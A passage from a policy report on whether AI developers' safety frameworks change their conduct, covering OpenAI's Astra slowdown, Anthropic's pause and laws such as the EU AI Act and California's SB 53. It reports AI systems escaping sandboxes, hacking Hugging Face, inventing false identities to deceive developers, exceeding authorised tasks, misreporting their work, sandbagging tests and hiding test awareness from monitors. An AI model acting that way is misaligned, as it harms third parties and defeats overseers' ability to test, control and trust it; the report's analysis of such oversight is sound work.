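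OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as before release for models at the "Critical" level. OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the slowdown may be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

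OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that the model met the threshold and reports that the company delayed parts of development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. The model was on the market by 11 September, at most five weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, by mistaking it for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

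Astra passes the timing test, since OpenAI changed course when its own tests pointed to a threshold. But the company had other reasons to be careful that summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons for concern: the evidence about Astra, and an incident in which the company's AI had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the same day that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing. Almost any company would tighten its security after its AI accidentally hacked another company, with or without a safety framework.

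OpenAI could also expect the government to object. In June the Trump administration had asked it to release an earlier model, GPT-5.6, in stages and let officials approve customers one by one, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

The framework explains why OpenAI singled out Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, and why it applied restrictions before the model was finished. The incident and the government's request would explain a general tightening of security, but they explain these two choices less well. Without a framework, OpenAI would probably still have done something in August 2026, but started later in the process or done less.

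OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. In late September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model had invented false identities to deceive developers and sent malicious code to software projects. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it said were real.

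### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

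That bar does not appear to be one of the framework's thresholds, none of which covers deception. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes the decision as seemingly unilateral. The framework could still have influenced the decision indirectly. If GPT-6.1 Astra was about as good at hacking as its predecessor, the framework would have required strong safeguards against unauthorised actions, and a model that exceeds its instructions more often is harder to safeguard. But Jain gave the test results, not this requirement, as the reason for the decision.

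There is also a commercial explanation. Companies pay for AI agents to do a particular job and report honestly on it, so a new version that does both worse is a poorer product, regardless of any catastrophic risk.

The cancellation was embarrassing and probably expensive. It came the day before DevDay, OpenAI's conference for software developers, and Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He also sees signs that investors were reacting badly to the industry's talk of safety problems, which makes it less plausible that OpenAI cancelled the launch to attract attention. But OpenAI kept the same base model for later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the loss was closer to a month or two of sales of an improved model than to the cost of training one.

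Other circumstances made the delay easier for OpenAI to accept. Earlier in September, heavy use of Astra had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company that cannot serve all its customers loses less by postponing a launch. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety*), so showing restraint had some political value.

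### Anthropic's delay and release pause

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and to protect its weights better. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

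Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were not good enough for more capable models. It limited its staff's use of one such model while it strengthened monitoring. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei calling these delays costly and saying training could start even later if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

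In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's actions "voluntary and unilateral". The company's framework promises a delay only in certain competitive situations, and Amodei does not say that Anthropic was in one. He explains that it had decided to hold its next generation of models to a higher standard than it could meet at the time. The framework comes closer to covering the release pause, since protection against misuse is one of the framework's main subjects, but Amodei again refers to what the company believed such models needed.

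The dates make a connection possible. Anthropic had declared on 10 November that it met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and it was still working out the implications. But Amodei had already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. The simplest reading is that management changed its mind about how dangerous the situation was and went beyond the written policy.

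Anthropic accepted a six-week delay, which Amodei considers substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to safety projects. Its existing models stayed on sale, however, so the only revenue it lost was the extra that new models would have brought.

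Investors did not seem worried about the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news. One morning's price is weak evidence, because investors may have been reacting to something else in the announcement. If they did approve of the delay, Anthropic could have chosen it for the sake of its reputation alone, and the delay would then count as business as usual.

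A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked how outsiders could tell the pause from a normal training cycle, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and needed the computers for later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That offers some protection, but more against an outright lie than against a conveniently timed pause. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, and sometimes does not. He also thinks circumstances sometimes force the company's decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

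### How much time did the delay buy?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. For a 42-day delay, that is 5 to 7% of its length. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is probably small mainly because Anthropic's research continued, so it could start training in January with better methods than it had in November.

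Anthropic's other new measure may matter more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Because the wait applies to each new model, the delays add up. The group's model predicts that keeping the rule throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the point at which AI can fully automate AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the point at which it can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. This result doesn't independently support the group's estimates, because any error in the model would affect both sets of results.

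Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic has adopted. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates measure how much later dangerous AI arrives, not how much safer it is. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its model weights from theft, the benefit could be far greater than that of a three-day delay in dangerous AI. The estimates are still relevant to the cost test, because a pause that slows a company's progress by a few days probably reduces its lead only slightly, even if the company loses some revenue.

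### Late reports and missing ones

Companies have also missed promises that were much easier to keep. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a short report on a model's abilities and safety tests, until 16 April. Google said this was because the March release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report and told the news site TechCrunch that it did not need one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

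Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety framework on 10 February 2025 and promised an update within three months, but released it on 20 August, more than three months late. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July and published the model card six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, told critics that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities.

Companies have also rushed safety tests or left them incomplete. *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into about a week in May 2024 to meet a launch date, months after adopting its trial framework. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff. Anthropic has admitted to late and incomplete tests. Jackson writes that in 2026 OpenAI's agents accessed medical data held by the Australian government and that the company seemingly did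 not tell officials for weeks.

Google and xAI may have finished their tests on time and only written the reports late. Even so, these cases help show how much a promise alone influences a company. When OpenAI slowed Astra, it had to consider an embarrassing accident and a nervous government as well as its framework. With model cards, the promise is often the main reason to publish on time, and companies have several times failed to do so. Words such as "experimental" and "frontier" make this easier to justify, because the company decides which models they describe.

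The missed promises are probably not a representative sample, since journalists rarely write about a model card that appears on schedule. Without a count of all the reports that were due, nobody can calculate how often companies publish them late.

### Who could serve as a comparison group?

The comparison test is currently the weakest of the three. Twelve companies have frameworks, including nearly all the leading American developers. The most capable developers without one are mostly Chinese, and they differ from OpenAI and Anthropic in many other ways.

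One government evaluation shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a framework. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no published framework, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards. The American models it tested complied with 8%. The lack of a framework may not explain the gap, because DeepSeek also gave its models away for anyone to modify, faced different laws and had different customers. American companies were also training their models to refuse harmful requests before any of them had a framework.

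The study of the White House commitments by Wang and colleagues also cannot show what a company would have done if it had refused to sign, because all sixteen companies they scored had signed. Their scores can show which signatories published more evidence.

Accidents are also inconclusive evidence of whether frameworks change what companies do. Johnson notes that during the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta escaped from test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. All four companies had frameworks, so having a framework does not prevent every such accident. A framework might still make accidents rarer, but finding out would require a comparison with equally capable models at companies without one.

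The companies' big decisions also came close together, which makes it hard to tell whether the frameworks caused them. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their slowdowns between August and November 2026, as one would expect if their models reached dangerous levels at about the same time and their frameworks worked. But in the same months, warnings from former researchers spread widely, employees resigned, and American voters turned against the industry in the midterm elections. A company that feared regulation would also have slowed down that autumn.

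Frameworks have probably affected when companies add safeguards and which models get them, most clearly for Claude Opus 4 and Astra. But two of the most expensive decisions, the cancelled launch and the six-week delay, seem to have come from managers who went beyond the written rules. Those managers may have relied on tests and staff that the frameworks had helped to establish, so the frameworks could have had an indirect effect that nobody can yet measure. There is no public case of a framework stopping a release that a company's leaders wanted.

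### Records that would allow a proper test

Internal plans would be the most useful evidence. If a company recorded its intended training and release dates before it ran its safety tests, an evaluator could measure a delay against that schedule. This would also test the suspicion that Anthropic's six-week delay was part of a normal cycle. The evaluator could then use budgets and computing logs to check whether machines sat idle during the delay or were just moved to other work.

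Evaluators would also need to know what safety staff advised and how managers responded. If records showed that OpenAI's leaders cancelled a planned launch after the company's safety group opposed it, that would be strong evidence that the framework mattered. If leaders repeatedly rejected the group's advice, that would suggest the opposite.

If evaluators had test scores and safeguards for every model, including those below a framework's threshold, they could make a comparison like the one economists made at the boundary of Europe's emissions trading rules. Suppose a framework requires filters for any model that scores 50 or more on a weapons test. Models that score 48 and 52 are about equally dangerous, so if only the model that scores 52 gets filters, the rule probably explains the difference. If protection increases gradually as scores rise from 30 to 70, with no jump at 50, ordinary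 caution is a better explanation. An outsider would have to record the scores, because a company could otherwise adjust a test to keep a model below the threshold. Evaluators would also need to pool models from several companies to have enough near the threshold.

Finally, companies could disclose how much they spent on safety tests and how many days they tested each model for, starting from before they adopted their frameworks. Companies adopted frameworks at different times between September 2023 and February 2025, so an evaluator could check whether testing increased at each company soon after its own adoption date or across the whole industry at once. AI companies presumably still have figures from before adoption, which most German industries lacked. Much of this material is commercially sensitive, but outside evaluators could examine it in confidence and publish only the results. Anthropic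 has already given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to that of its employees.

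## Are AI safety frameworks becoming law?

The European Union and California require the largest AI developers to write a safety framework and follow it, and New York will do so from January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law.

### Own promises and public standards

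A law can make each company keep its own promises, or it can make every company meet a government standard. Suppose company A has promised to withhold any model that scores above 50 on a weapons test, while company B has promised only to "consider" extra safeguards. Each releases a model that scores 60 and adds no safeguards. Only A has broken a law that enforces companies' own frameworks, but both have broken a law that sets the limit at 50.

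Enforcing promises therefore gives companies a reason to write like B, much as German firms had reason to pledge less once their pledges became the basis for emission limits. A company can also weaken a promise before keeping it becomes inconvenient. In July 2026, KQED reported a Future of Life Institute warning that many leading AI companies were quietly walking back their safety commitments. A law that enforces only a company's current framework does little to stop companies from doing this.

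### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a public standard. Since 2 August 2025 it has imposed duties on the developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Whatever the developer of such a model has promised voluntarily, Article 55 requires it to test the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

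The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers four months ago, on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model.

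Duties such as reducing systemic risk are very broad, and most of the detail is in a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. A company that signs must write its own "Safety and Security Framework" and give it to the Commission's AI Office. The framework must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines measurable levels of danger, and it may proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Unlike with a purely voluntary framework, a regulator can challenge these decisions.

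Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties. Mistral had published no framework under the Seoul commitments. By signing the code, it agreed to write one for any model that poses systemic risk, though it may not have to publish the whole document.

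The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before Anthropic published the first framework, so broken promises did not prompt the EU's rules. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A year later, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for these models instead, using codes of conduct with no penalties at first. The EU did adopt a code, but backed it with binding law.

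The closest climate precedent for the EU's AI Act is EU emissions trading. In both cases Germany preferred self-regulation, and the EU's lawmaking procedure let other governments and the European Parliament push for binding rules. However, the AI Act had no equivalent of the Kyoto Protocol, so the pressure to legislate came from alarm about a new technology rather than from an international obligation.

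### California's two bills

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, would have set a public standard by prohibiting companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, it would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Eight members of Congress from California called the underlying concerns "hypothetical", and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

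Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, used their "trust, but verify" approach to expand a second bill, SB 53, as he explained in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and comply with it. "Large" means a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law concerns catastrophic risks, roughly those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Companies must explain whether and how they manage these risks. They may change their frameworks if they publish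 and justify any material change within 30 days.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A single penalty of that size is small for this industry and would give a company little reason to delay a profitable launch. The law may have more effect by embarrassing companies, since a court finding that a company broke its own safety policy would be hard to explain to customers.

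A company also has some choice about which of its promises become binding. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The voluntary policy contained the general promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped two months later.

Some of SB 53's disclosure rules are stricter than what companies had promised voluntarily. A company may remove trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law). It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The public sees much less, because people cannot obtain incident reports through records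 requests and the office will not start publishing summary reports until 2027 (CalMatters, 2025).

The enforceable duties require developers to publish, report and follow their own plans. None of these is a duty to be careful, although the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of Cal OES, the state's emergency office, repeats the legislature's view that "collective safety" depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks.

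### The first tests of SB 53

The first public allegation of a violation came within six weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cyberattacks, the first to reach that level. The company replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Fortune, 2026). It interpreted its framework as requiring the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it judged this model could not do. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute was therefore about what OpenAI had meant, and had little to do with whether the model was safe enough.

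In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in a hack of Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the emergency office said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law requires reports only for a short list of incidents, such as those involving death or injury, and its provision on deceptive models applies only outside evaluations. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

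OpenAI also chose what outsiders could investigate. At its invitation, METR and Redwood Research studied an 18-day period, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company had responded. A law requiring audits would at least have given an auditor grounds to ask about both. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

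California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under older and more general laws. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies, and endangers the public through its testing. The first two allegations resemble enforcement of a company's promises. The nuisance claim is closer to a public standard, because a court could find OpenAI's conduct dangerous even if it complied with the company's policies.

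Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. But in its complaint, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the press covered only a small part of the total, and SB 53's reporting rules had not made the rest public.

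California has since passed AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognised system for auditing AI, including independent verification organisations. Governor Newsom signed both bills in September. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes California as the third state with such a system, after Connecticut and Virginia.

The closest climate precedent for SB 53 is Tokyo's compulsory emissions trading program, which the city introduced while Japan's national government was deadlocked. California also acted when Congress had not. But Tokyo's program imposed limits on emitters, while SB 53 mainly made an existing industry practice mandatory.

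### New York

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after she and legislators agreed to remove the ban and bring the text close to SB 53. SB 53 had itself mirrored New York's original bill, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

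The final act requires large developers to publish and follow their safety protocols. It is tougher than California's law in some respects. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

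Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act did not follow a missed target. Alex Bores, the legislator who wrote it, compared AI safety to national security, telling Mission Local that "you don't wait for an attack and then decide what to do about it".

### Washington

The main federal debate has been over preemption, where a national law overrides state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later.

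Since then, legislators have tried to trade preemption of state laws for some federal safety rules. In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

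A Senate draft went further in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft included a duty of care and a power for the government to block unsafe models, though it would also override state laws. A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. It would be a public standard, because a court could find a company negligent even if it had followed its own framework. Company B in the earlier example could no longer avoid liability by promising little.

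The White House chose self-regulation. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary joint commitment with Trump on controls and audits, which also calls for a board committee at each company to review the auditors' findings. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump praised the companies' "self-policing", though the accord said the government might "codify these steps" later. The accord may be a step towards law or a substitute for it. Keidanren's plan was both at different times, and it was a substitute for a long time.

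| Rules | Must a company follow its own framework? | Must it meet a public standard? | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if it signs the code | Yes, in broad terms | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | $1 million per violation | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | No | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 2027 |
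| Senate draft | Not the main duty | Yes, a duty of care | Not settled | Not law |
| White House accord | Promises controls and audits | No | None | Voluntary |

### What the companies asked for

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. After legislators amended it, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed, while OpenAI did not support it until Newsom had signed it.

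*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 was weakened after pressure from the technology industry. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

A year later, in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by covering models still in training or testing and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes it as the first major developer to seek changes to the law. The proposal was narrow. It would cover conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, much like the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI made the request ten days before the legislative session ended.

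OpenAI calls its wider strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that later become the national standard. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, says he wants a national law in early 2027 with compulsory safety standards and a way to pause development. This position makes commercial sense, because a company already paying for precautions gains if its rivals must pay for them too, and one national rule is cheaper to follow than fifty state rules. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, pointed out that less than a year earlier some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

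The AI industry also funded both sides. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes separate state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million promised by donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It made Bores its first target when he ran for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Wiener, who was also running for Congress, received hundreds of thousands of dollars from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The climate federations had mostly argued together for voluntary action, whereas the leading AI companies paid for opposing campaigns. That division makes it harder for the industry to block a law.

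### The pressures of late 2026

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for a way to slow AI development. In September an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the dangers, and attention to AI risk surged. Two months later Democrats won both houses of Congress. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI had decided few races, but that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly. It also judged that strong legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.

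Japan in 2009 is a better guide than Canada to whether the midterms will help supporters of a federal law. Canada adopted a national carbon price after a change of government, but Japan's new majority failed to pass the compulsory emissions trading scheme it had promised. The Hugging Face attack was a visible failure, like the European car makers' missed average emissions target. But the Commission had warned the car makers that it would legislate if they failed, and Washington had made no such threat to AI companies.

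On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's unfair competition law, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

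These warnings make it hard for the companies to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. They do not prove that a particular practice is unlawful, and a judge may be reluctant to halt an industry that legislators have chosen to regulate lightly. The case is only weeks old, but it could discourage candour even if the plaintiffs lose, because executives who expect their risk estimates to be quoted in court have a reason not to publish them. That would weaken safety frameworks, which depend on companies describing the dangers of their own models.

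### Did frameworks prepare the ground or narrow the law?

There is direct evidence that voluntary frameworks made legislation easier. Legislators noted in the opening findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. The law then made the practice compulsory. Legislators could require a kind of document that already existed, and companies that had been publishing it for two years could hardly argue that it was unworkable. Japan's GX League prepared companies for compulsory emissions trading in a similar way.

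The evidence for narrowing is also strong. Both American bills began with a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and ended as duties to publish a plan and follow it. The frameworks do not fully explain this change. Newsom's veto message objected mainly that SB 1047 focused on the largest and most expensive models instead of how people used them, and other opponents worried about innovation. Lobbying would probably have been fierce without any frameworks. The frameworks gave legislators a milder option to adopt once the stricter one had failed, much as Keidanren's plan gave Japanese officials an alternative to a carbon tax. The same frameworks existed in Europe, but the law there still imposed duties that do not depend on them.

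The narrower law may still have been worth having, because a bill with a ban might have met another veto. But a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have moved state AI policy forward by about two years, which would have made compulsory audits possible before the summer of 2026.

Supporters of SB 53 see it as a first stage. The American Enterprise Institute argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, similarly argues that the law will produce evidence for better policies later. One of its 13 authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has since joined OpenAI, but the argument is reasonable on its merits. However, it depends on the evidence reaching the state. The law did not require a report of the most serious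 known incident of its first year, and four months later the attorney general was still seeking the details in court.

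## Where does the comparison with climate plans break down?

AI safety frameworks differ from the climate plans in at least seven ways that could affect how well they work. Two favour the AI frameworks, four count against them, and one does both.

| | Climate plans | AI frameworks | Likely effect on AI frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Mostly federations | Single companies | Stronger |
| Number of participants | Thousands of plants | About a dozen developers | Stronger |
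| Measurement | Fuel and emissions | Tests of what a model can do | Weaker |
| Harm | Builds up steadily | Rare and severe | Weaker |
| Timescale | A decade or more | Weeks or months between models | Mixed |
| Cost | Many energy savings pay for themselves | Many safeguards cost sales or time | Weaker |
| Firms that stay out | Add their own emissions | Can cause a disaster alone | Weaker |

### Named companies, and few of them

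AI companies write their own frameworks, so outsiders can rank the companies by name. Nobody could have ranked Japanese cement makers this way from Keidanren's totals. Wang and colleagues ranked AI companies on the White House commitments, and the Future of Life Institute ranks them in its AI Safety Index. In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth, and xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh.

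The largest developers have weakened their commitments despite being ranked. They might have weakened them further without the rankings, but reputation is evidently not enough to make a company maintain its commitments.

The small number of AI developers should help more, because it makes close examination of each one more practical. Britain's climate agreements covered about 12,000 sites, whereas twelve AI companies have frameworks. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the pace of research at Anthropic. At that speed, one team would need about 2,500 years to examine all the British sites. Keidanren's plan also seemed to work better in concentrated industries, though the statistical link was weak.

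### Tests instead of fuel bills

The basic measurements are less certain for AI than for industrial emissions. A cement works can calculate its emissions from the fuel it burns and the cement it makes. Economists argued about what those emissions would have been without a plan, but rarely about how much fuel a kiln had used.

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 1,000 times and never sees it try to deceive anyone. The evaluator can then be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that the true rate under those conditions is below about 0.3%. If customers use the model a million times a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean about 3,000 attempts at deception daily. Even this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

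That is a poor assumption in 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise a test or exploit loopholes in it. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that some models reason about how to respond strategically. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills (known as sandbagging) or act more cooperatively than it would elsewhere.

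Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, finds in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that this effect increasingly influences black-box tests, in which the evaluator sees only a model's inputs and outputs. It argues that evaluators need access to the model's inner workings. Only the developer can grant that access, so outside checks become more dependent on the developer.

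Evaluators have also relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. The forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes models that recognise a test without mentioning it in their reasoning. It tentatively attributes this to Anthropic accidentally letting the written reasoning of two models, Mythos and Opus 4.7, influence their training. This may have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor. If this explanation is right, a developer can unintentionally make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence for evaluators.

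A model that finds and exploits a hidden software flaw clearly has that skill, whether or not it detected the test. A low score is much weaker evidence, because the model may lack the skill or may be hiding it. Test errors therefore mostly make models look less capable, and so safer, than they are.

A framework can partly make up for this by requiring safeguards unless the company can rule out a dangerous ability. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI restricted Astra, when they could no longer rule one out. Under such a rule, worse tests lead to more safeguards. But the company decides what it can rule out, and the rule becomes more expensive as it covers more models, so the company is more tempted to relax it.

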